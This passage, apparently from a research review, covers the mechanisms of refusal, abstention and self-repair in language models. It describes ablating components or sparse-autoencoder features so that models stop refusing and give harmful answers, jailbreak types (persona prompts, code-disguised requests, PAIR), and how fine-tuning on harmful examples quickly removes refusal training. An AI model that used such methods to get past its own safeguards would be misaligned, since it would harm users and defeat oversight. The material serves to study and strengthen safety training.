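- Resetting the 200 features that most favor "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection.

These results rule out a simple push along one direction, but almost any large disturbance might still weaken "No". The gate features make this plausible. One of the top gates responds to phrases such as "look no further", so it doesn't seem specific to questions about injected thoughts. If injections suppress general "No" features, they should also favor "Yes" on other questions. The absence of false positives doesn't rule this out, because those trials contained no injection. A more direct test would be to ask Gemma unrelated questions during the same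 injections while recording the gates.

Models that report injected thoughts may be detecting that something is unusual, rather than that someone has changed their activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept, without changing their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. This result weakens the case for calling the behavior introspection, but an anomaly signal could still pass through a gate.

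### A task without "Yes" or "No"

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided the "Yes" problem by asking the model where the injection was. Their prompt listed ten labeled words. They added a concept vector at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They studied the model's own attention heads because transcoders only approximate a model. They also scored the first word of the answer instead of using another model as a judge.

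They found 32 "gate heads" that affect whether the model names a position, and one or two later "router heads" that affect which position it names. They then took the heads' values from runs with an injection and inserted them into runs without one. The table shows how often the model named any position.

| Heads given injected values | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
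| Router heads | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The interaction, computed as it was earlier for the detector and gate, is about 21 percentage points in Gemma, 11 in Qwen and close to zero in Llama. In Llama, the effects of the two groups mostly add, so the support for calling one a gate on the other is weak. The first row comes from only 180 prompts per model, so each interaction could be off by several points.

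Another experiment gives better evidence of which group is the gate, which an interaction can't show. Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' values from an injection at one word and the router heads' values from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent. The router heads therefore carry the location, and the gate heads mainly affect whether the model reports one.

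Resetting the gate heads during a real injection raised Gemma's "none" answers from 23.8 to 80.7 percent. Also supplying the router heads with injected values lowered this only to 73.7 percent. If the gate heads worked only by switching on the router heads, supplying those values would have restored the reports, so the gate heads must also affect the answer by another route.

Injecting random vectors of the same size didn't make the models name a position more often than injecting nothing. That counts against the idea that any large disturbance suppresses the default answer. But Zou and colleagues had chosen the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts because they worked well with concept vectors, which put random vectors at a disadvantage.

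A location signal is also easy to find in models that can't report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a similar task with nine sentences on checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. Early in training, a probe found the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. The probe was right 37.2 percent of the time even before any training, so evidence of a disturbance seems to spread through a transformer almost automatically.

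### The commit-abstain circuit

A model can also hold back an answer because it lacks the information to give one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured the model's preference just before it begins to reply:

Δ = (highest score for a token that starts an answer) − (highest score for a token that starts an admission of ignorance)

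The model leans toward answering if Δ is positive. Like Nam and colleagues, they gave each attention head a multiplier between 0 and 1, and they did the same for each MLP. They fitted all the multipliers together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the fit twice, once with pressure to open every multiplier and once with pressure to close every one. They call components that stay open despite the pressure to close "commitment-promoting", and those that stay closed despite the pressure to open "abstention-promoting". In the median model, 5.2 percent of components fell into one of these groups.

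Fitting everything together can reveal components that matter only in combination, but it doesn't separate sources from gates. Give the gate and the detector in the earlier toy model the multipliers m₁ and m₂:

R = (m₁·c)(m₂·d) − 2

The multipliers appear only as a product, so setting either one to zero has the same effect. A fit that rewards refusing harmful requests would keep both nonzero and give the source and the gate the same label.

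The labels can also misrepresent what a component does. In Nguyen and colleagues' derivation, a component's label depends on whether it adds more to Δ on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Suppose a component lowers Δ by 1 on answerable questions and by 3 on unanswerable ones. The method would label it commitment-promoting, even though it favors abstaining on both kinds of question, and more strongly on those where the model should abstain.

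This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more often, flipping 31.7 percent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 3.4 percent the other way. It also lowered the AUROC of Δ for separating answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. This group therefore seems to hold much of the information about which questions are answerable, which makes it more like a source than the other group.

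Removing the abstention-promoting components also made models answer more often, but lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, so these components seem mostly to shift every decision toward abstention by a similar amount. They tend to lie in later layers, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because this late correction is too weak.

Amplifying the components gives some support for that view. Moderate amplification of the abstention-promoting group, up to three times its normal strength, reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent but raised wrongly withheld answers from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Some answers to unanswerable questions remained even at 1,000 times normal strength, whereas amplifying the other group tenfold almost eliminated wrongly withheld answers. But such extreme amplification overwhelms the model's other signals, and Δ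 counts any token that doesn't start an admission of ignorance as the start of an answer, even the first token of gibberish. Part of this asymmetry may therefore come from damage to the model.

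## Removing several components at once

The earlier sections mostly dealt with behaviors that disappear while their source stays in the model. With self-repair, a behavior can instead survive the loss of its main source, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the source didn't matter.

Kevin Wang and colleagues found this kind of self-repair in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three "name mover" heads are largely responsible for copying the right name to the end. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over part of the copying. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might train it to work when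 parts are missing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so the behavior does not require dropout. They replaced one layer's output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer promote the model's top answer more strongly. Late MLP layers, which normally suppress the top answer, suppressed it less once the ablated layer had stopped promoting it. In the middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70 percent of the ablation's effect on the top answer.

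Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many late heads showed this self-repair, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the score rose above its original level. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

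### Repair without a backup

A model can offset the loss of a component without having a backup for it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a token's score, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component can also remove the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, although no other component replaced the early one. A head that contributed 4 to a refusal score could therefore appear to contribute only 1.2.

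Normalization causes some of the repair too. Before a transformer computes its token scores, it divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows. The score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (old score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution)

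If the old score is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough.

The final normalization multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, so it can hardly change which token ranks first. It can distort measured refusal scores but is unlikely to keep a model refusing.

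### Ablating each component twice

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by measuring each candidate's effect in two conditions. They ablate the candidate u in the intact model, and then again after removing a chosen set of primary components. The score is the growth in its effect:

score(u) = E(u, primary set removed) − E(u, primary set intact)

Here E is the average squared change in the token scores, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, even if it is important in both.

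The earlier toy model with two detectors and a gate shows what removing several components at once adds. Its refusal score is R = c·max(d₁, d₂) − 2, where both detectors output 4 on a harmful request and the gate c is 1. For simplicity, we measure the effect as the change in R.

| Component | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the first detector | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second detector | 0 | 4 | 4 |
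| Gate | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The growth score identifies the second detector, which single ablations miss, and does not flag the gate. If the researcher removes both detectors first, the gate's effect falls from 4 to 0, a growth of −4. Positive growth therefore indicates parts that can substitute for the primary set, and negative growth indicates parts that depend on it.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their construction, slightly simplified, uses a variable q that is 1 while the primary component works and 0 after its removal. A backup has activation b = 1, and the output is

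R = q + (1 − q)·b

With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup or adjusting it slightly changes nothing, because the factor 1 − q is zero. In the intact model, a component n with an activation of 1 that never affects the output would have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as b, so any score based on these must rank the two equally. When q = 0, the output is b, and removing the backup eliminates the output entirely. The factor 1 − q therefore gates the backup, and the primary component keeps that gate closed when q = 1.

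The proof shows that such scores can fail, not that they usually do, and it covers only scores that measure one component at a time. On GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues could find most of the backups in the intact model by checking which heads attend to the right name or have outputs that rise and fall with those of the name movers. Those checks require knowing what the primary heads do or which heads they are, and researchers know much less about either for refusal.

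### The GPT-2 example

GPT-2 small normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. The table shows how far this margin falls when Gong and colleagues remove the heads individually and together.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects predict. The interaction between the two groups, computed as it was for the detector and the gate, is 2.57 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 1.27 = −0.72. The negative sign means that each group can partly replace the other, unlike the detector and the gate, whose interaction was positive because each needed the other. Almost half of the margin remains after removing all eleven heads, so other components must contribute.

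To test the growth score, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and used the score to rank the other 141 heads. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution score from the intact model. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758, so most of the gain comes from comparing effects before and after it. The ranking is less accurate at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are known backups.

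The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, so the growth isn't a general reaction to damage.

They also tested whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they fixed the eight top-ranked heads' outputs at their values in the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. It fell by 1.97 for heads chosen because they fire together with the name movers, though only three of those were known backups. A large drop shows that a group of heads matters for the repair, but not that it is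 the group identified in earlier work.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried. In eight other models, removing heads selected using the score along with the primary set damaged the models' ability to continue repeated text more than removing random heads did. A gradient-based score from the intact model did about as well on average.

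### The dose law

Gong and colleagues describe backups as heads that stay inactive until the primary ones fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that a compensating component always responds to the main signal with a fixed strength, and that an ablation only reveals its response at a different signal level.

They studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different doses λ on the scale described earlier (1 is the intact signal, 0 is none and −1 is its opposite). At each dose, they measured the contribution E of a later component: how much the margin for the right verdict falls when that component takes its value from the partner statement. They found that, approximately,

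E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ measures how strongly their signal acts through the component. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive γ a relay and one with a negative γ a counterweight.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values are own = −0.195 and γ = −0.653.

| Dose to the core neurons | Contribution of the later neuron |
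|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.85 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.20 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 0.46 |

In the intact model, this neuron pushes against the correct verdict. Removing the core signal raises its contribution by 0.65, which would count as compensation in an ablation study. But the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict at a dose of 0, and starts to support it only when the dose falls below about −0.3.

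Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A nonzero slope doesn't establish that the response is a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance in each model, but a curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error. The data support a smooth response between −1 and 1, for which a line is a good first approximation. Beyond −1, the response levels off.

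If the law holds, the amount of apparent self-repair depends on the dose an ablation delivers. Mean ablation delivers an average dose of about 0 in a balanced set, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for some pairs of statements. In GPT-2 small, the dose from mean-ablating one name mover fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8 percent of prompt pairs, and the dose from ablating another fell outside it for 40 percent.

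Taking the replacement from a random donor in a balanced set is more erratic. A donor of the same kind leaves the signal roughly intact and one of the opposite kind roughly reverses it, so the average over many runs may look like a removal even though few individual runs removed the signal. This variation in how much the signal changes could cause some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since a component with a fixed slope would seem to compensate by a different amount each time.

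Normalization probably explains another part of it. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the response in the three neurons they checked, but they swapped signals instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector.

### Switch or standing response

The two groups tested many of the same heads in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues applied doses to two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten responded roughly linearly with reliable negative slopes, and four of those seven are on the list of eight known backups. A head that suppresses whatever name the model is about to give had by far the strongest response.

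An experiment by Gong and colleagues also suggests that the response is graded. They turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured how much the margin depended on the backups at each step.

| Name mover output removed | Further loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The backups already have some effect in the intact model, and that effect grows by nearly the same amount at every step. If they all switched on at the same level, the effect would stay flat and then jump. However, these figures are averages over heads and prompts. The average would also rise gradually if each head switched on at a different level, or if the same head switched on at different levels for different prompts. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted also describe averages.

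The results differ most clearly for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 after they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of only −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero. The head might be a real switch, and they say their results don't rule this out. But they changed two name movers instead of three, and they measured the head's total effect instead of its direct effect. With a different reference convention, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

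As a group, the eight backups support the right name throughout, so "opposition" is also a poor description of them. Together they push toward that name by 0.57 in the intact model and by 1.68 when the name movers are removed. Their slope is negative because their contribution shrinks as the main signal grows.

The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes 1 − q to the output. Treating q as the dose gives E = 1 − λ, which is Ahmad and colleagues' law with own = 1 and γ = −1. So a backup can have no effect in the intact model and still respond linearly to the dose.

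They differ on whether a small loss of the main signal produces a small response. To settle this, researchers could lower the signal from its normal level in many small steps and look at individual prompts instead of averages. They could also raise the signal slightly above normal, which neither group did. This should reduce the contribution of a component with a standing negative slope but have no effect on a switch that is already off.

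### Silent features in refusal

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of self-repair in refusal. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a set of sparse-autoencoder features that, when ablated together, turned a refusal into a harmful answer. They found such a set for about 33 percent of the prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 70 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

Of the features in these sets, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the prompts in question. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing in the intact model. Yet leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts that produced harmful answers from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Some of them must have become active once the other features were ablated.

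This comparison works like the freezing test on GPT-2 small, because zero is the silent features' normal value on these prompts. Ablating them keeps them from responding, and letting them respond prevents many of the harmful answers, which is good evidence that their response helps keep the model from complying. As a control, ablating equally many randomly chosen active features produced harmful answers on no prompts in Llama and on five in Gemma.

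Whether the silent features are backup *sources* is much less clear. In Llama, 74 percent of them became active on special system tokens, and about 97 percent of those did so on the token that marks the start of the text. Attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so nothing the model computes at the first token can depend on the request. A feature that becomes active there therefore can't be a second detector of harm. It could be a general push toward refusal, part of a gate, or a side effect of the disturbance that changes how the model answers.

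Another test by Prakash and colleagues also fits a general push. When they strengthened such features at the first token in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to answer. In Llama, the same procedure produced broken text containing the word "no". Gemma's silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and only 16 percent of their activity was at the first token, so some of them could carry information about the request.

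Finding these features inactive doesn't settle the dispute about switches either. A sparse autoencoder sets weak features to exactly zero, so a signal that grows smoothly can look as if it suddenly switches on. The features are also somewhat arbitrary. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features.

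### Using joint removal to look for a source

Joint removal can reveal a source that single ablations miss, but researchers must already have a primary set to compute the growth score. When two sources are fully redundant, neither looks primary under ablation. The table of predictions for the toy models suggests that researchers could instead find a first candidate by insertion, remove it, and look for components whose effect has grown.

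Removing several components at once may identify only relays. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups act near the end, and earlier heads supply information about which name to copy. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups also copy names in other text, and that they start doing so in this task if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. This suggests both groups respond to a shared signal from earlier in the model.

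Refusal could work the same way, with one harm signal feeding several late heads. The model would then keep refusing after losing any one of these heads, and a researcher might wrongly infer that refusal has several sources. Removing all of the heads together would stop the refusals but leave the harm signal in place. Joint removal therefore needs either a check for the signal in earlier layers or a rescue test alongside it.

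For refusal, most of this remains to be tested. There is no list of known backups to check a search against, and Gong and colleagues tested their score only on names and repeated text. In Phi-4-mini, disabling ten heads stopped most refusals, while disabling only the leading candidate did not, but nobody has reported whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the ten separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues mention refusal only to conjecture that erasing the refusal direction may release components that already oppose it, and that this would explain any partial recovery of refusal.

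An experiment on this would need to record refusal scores, because counts of refusals can make a gradual change look abrupt. The toy model's score falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 to −1, but this appears in the counts as two refusals followed by an answer.

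## What training builds and what retraining brings back

Ablation and patching work on a finished model, but training also provides evidence. Comparing a model before and after safety training shows what the training changed. In OLMo-3, for example, the refusal direction was mostly new. Retraining an edited model shows how easily a lost behavior comes back, which gives a rough idea of how much of it remained after the edit.

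### Preference training and toxicity

In an early comparison of this kind, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The model's toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

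Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, but the neurons became less active because small changes across earlier layers had shifted the residual stream. When the researchers made seven of these neurons respond more strongly, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic capability rather than removing it.

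The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because every other parameter also stayed above 0.99 even though DPO more than halved toxicity. The reactivation test is better evidence that the toxic neurons still work, but it doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them. A strong enough boost to those neurons could raise the toxicity score even if DPO had worked mostly through other neurons.

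In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models from before DPO and set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. They used a different toxicity classifier from the first study, so GPT-2 medium starts with a higher score.

| Model | Before DPO | Toxic neurons set to post-DPO levels | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
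|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52 and 58 percent of them contributed less along the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Setting the activations in all four groups to their post-DPO levels lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models and almost as much in the other two. The test is one-sided, though, because it leaves out the changes that increase toxicity.

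So Lee and colleagues were right that the toxic neurons survive, but no single gate seems to hold them back.

### How fast a suppressed behavior returns

In a relearning test, researchers train an edited model on examples of the lost behavior and count the steps until it returns. The count means little without a comparison model that never had the behavior, since some behaviors are quick to learn from scratch.

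In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the models could forget. The language has four levels of rules, in which each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols in one of six ways. The researchers then continued training on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped using the other three, the "deleted" rules, when generating text. But when deleted rules appeared earlier in a text, the models went on predicting the next symbol almost as well as possible for orders of magnitude more training steps. This is better evidence that knowledge of the rules survived than a probe alone would give, because the models were using the information.

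The deleted rules' representations did eventually decay, but through random drift in the weights rather than the steady push that suppressed the rules. A steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt after t steps, where η is the learning rate. Random pushes partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make a steady change take three times as many steps and a random drift nine times as many. Suppression slowed as predicted for a steady change, while the loss of representations slowed as predicted for random drift. The representations also decayed on the same schedule when Luo and colleagues stopped the training from pushing down rules that were already suppressed.

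They then retrained one model on the full language from different starting points and compared it with the same network trained from random weights. When retraining began after suppression but before the representations decayed, the model recovered the rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. When it began after the decay, the model recovered only the top-level rules faster.

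A fast return indicates that a behavior survived, but a slow return doesn't show that it is gone. Relearning began to slow while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, because the continued training had made those rules less and less probable and retraining had to undo that first. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

The same researchers found a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French within 100 steps of the switch. It recovered at once if they reintroduced French before its representations of French deteriorated, but relearned the language much more slowly if they reintroduced it later.

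Work on *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, gives mixed results. Researchers usually compare the unlearned model with one retrained without that data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that after training on just five of the forgotten examples, models from two unlearning methods passed 90 percent accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than retrained models did. Models from a third method did not recover in the time allowed. In *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators, unlearned models produced more of the forgotten class than the retrained model after 50 updates for faces, but less for handwritten digits. The digit result may have the same explanation as the result for the lowest-level rules, namely that further training first had to undo the suppression.

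*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds a third model to the comparison, a student trained from random weights to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. If the suppressed model relearns faster than the student, the advantage probably comes from something in the suppressed model's weights that training on its outputs didn't transfer.

Step counts can also be too coarse to measure how much of a secret is left in a model after editing. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a memorized secret out of a model, and retraining on the secret brought it back in one to three steps. The unedited model took two steps to reach the same threshold, so an edited model could reach it sooner than one that had never lost the secret. Fifty steps of training on other text from the same domain did not bring the secret back.

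The choice of retraining text matters even when the text doesn't contain the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones revived them much more than sentences on the same topic did. With one unlearning method, text on the same topic revived nothing, while text with the same structure restored forgotten keywords after a few updates. If forgotten material returns slowly, the researchers may have chosen the wrong text.

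### Why a fast return doesn't locate the source

Retraining can change any weight in the model, so how quickly it restores refusal doesn't show where the damage was. Take two edited versions of the toy model R = c·d − 2, both given a harmful request. In one, the gate c is partly closed, and R = 0.4·4 − 2 = −0.4. In the other, the detector d is damaged, and R = 1·1.6 − 2 = −0.4. Raising the gate to 0.6 in the first gives R = 0.4, and so does raising the detector to 2.4 in the second, so a modest change makes either model refuse again. Retraining could also build a route around the damage. A hidden behavior has to come back without new learning. Because retraining involves new learning, even an immediate return doesn't strictly establish that the behavior was hidden.

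A more specific test is to restore one part of the network without further training. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tried this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, and then reset one number, the bias that sets the threshold for B's output, to its earlier value. They measured how well the output separated inputs with B from inputs without it.

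When the compressing layer was kept fixed during suppression, resetting the bias raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.82, close to the original 0.85. When that layer was trained at the same rate as the rest, resetting the bias left the AUROC at 0.50, and a linear probe of the compressed numbers did little better. Suppression had mostly closed a gate in the first case, but in the second it had also weakened the source. The AUROC after suppression was 0.50 in both cases, so the output alone was not enough to distinguish them.

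Samanta and colleagues also show why it isn't enough for an output to return. Another change to B's output increased it mostly on inputs without B, and the AUROC fell to 0.16. A relearning test for refusal likewise needs harmless requests as a control.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by retraining only the layers after an ablated component. If selective refusals came back quickly, the earlier layers must still be supplying usable information about harm, but the original model might have based its refusals on different information.

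Internal measurements can help predict how much forgotten knowledge retraining will bring back. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible that knowledge remains inside a model. The score, measured before retraining, had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.71 with how much the model later recovered, but it didn't predict which facts would come back. Training models to lower the score made more of the knowledge return.

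### Different training, different components

If training determines which components carry refusal, a result from one chat model may not hold for another. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training the same three base models in three ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate good answers. The second adds written reasoning about whether each request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then used activation interchange to find the components with the largest effects on refusal. Positive numbers in the table mark components that promote refusal, and negative numbers mark those that work against it.

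| Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | An attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) | The MLPs in layers 37 (+0.25) and 39 (−0.44) | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs, promoting refusal | The MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | Late MLPs, led by layer 32 (+0.48) |

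The refusal directions also differed. In all three models, the directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

These components are poor candidates for the source of refusal. The Llama head with the largest effect reduces refusal, so it can't be the source. Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the whole residual stream at each layer first, then searched only the five layers with the largest effects. This method favors late layers wherever the decision starts, because late activations include what earlier layers computed.

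The models also differed in ways other than training method. Preference training used 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000. The models refused at very different rates, too. On one set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 34.3 percent of the time after imitation, 6.7 percent after imitation with reasoning, and 1.2 percent after preference training. Some of the differences between components may therefore reflect how strongly a model refuses rather than how it refuses.

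Some of the rankings were unstable too. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the order of Gemma's components had a rank correlation of only 0.45 after imitation and 0.39 after preference training, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning. Low correlations are expected when all the effects are similar in size. Even so, the differences make it risky to generalize from one chat model to another, even one built on the same base model. In Qwen3-8B, for example, attention heads played a minor role after all three kinds of training, so a search for safety heads like the one in Llama-2 might find little.

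### Tying refusal to harmfulness

Two further studies try to change how refusal works. *HARC* builds on Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and on the idea that jailbreaks exploit this separation.

The researchers first measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B during successful jailbreaks. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness signal high but lowered the refusal signal, as a closed gate would. Requests disguised as code lowered both. PAIR, an attack in which another model rewords the request, lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal, and Llama still complied. This last result is hard to explain if the refusal direction determines whether the model refuses.

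The method then trains the two signals to appear together. For a harmful prompt, p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the same measure for the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt. The training penalty is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

The penalty on harmful prompts disappears once both signals reach 0.5. Harmless prompts get a penalty if either signal is above zero, and similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Other loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its harmless answers close to the original ones.

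The formula for what the researchers call coupling adds two separate terms, so the pressure to raise p_ref is the same whether p_harm is 0 or 0.5. A model can satisfy the formula by producing both signals on the same prompts, without one causing the other.

The penalty improved the results. The table gives a harm score from 0 to 1, averaged over three jailbreak methods, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the models refused.

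| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harm | Llama: wrongly refused | Qwen2.5-7B: harm | Qwen: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Same, keeping harmless answers close to the original | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Same, with the penalty on both signals | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

In the last two rows, which are the fairest comparison, the penalty roughly halved the harm score and reduced wrongful refusals. But the study mostly assumes the source and gate account. The main test left out the persona prompts, which look most like a closed gate. It did include PAIR, and training raised both signals on PAIR prompts. So training changed both how strongly the model registers harm and how it responds to it, and either change could explain the lower scores.

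Requests disguised as code remained the hardest case. Llama's harm score on them fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The researchers say that the method can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists. That would fit the account, since opening a gate does nothing if no signal reaches it. They also say that the penalty has almost no gradient on such prompts because their activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions. But the formula implies the opposite, because the slope of a cosine similarity p along its direction is proportional to 1 − p², which is largest when p is 0. A simpler explanation for the small improvement is that the training data contained no requests of this kind.

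The protection was also easy to undo. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned the Llama model to its original behavior, about as quickly as it does after ordinary refusal training. Zhao and colleagues had found that training on harmful examples barely changes a model's judgment of harmfulness, but we can't tell from the speed alone whether that was true here. A more direct test of the coupling would be to remove the harmfulness direction before the trained layers and check whether the refusal signal falls further than in the original model.

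### Training several refusal directions

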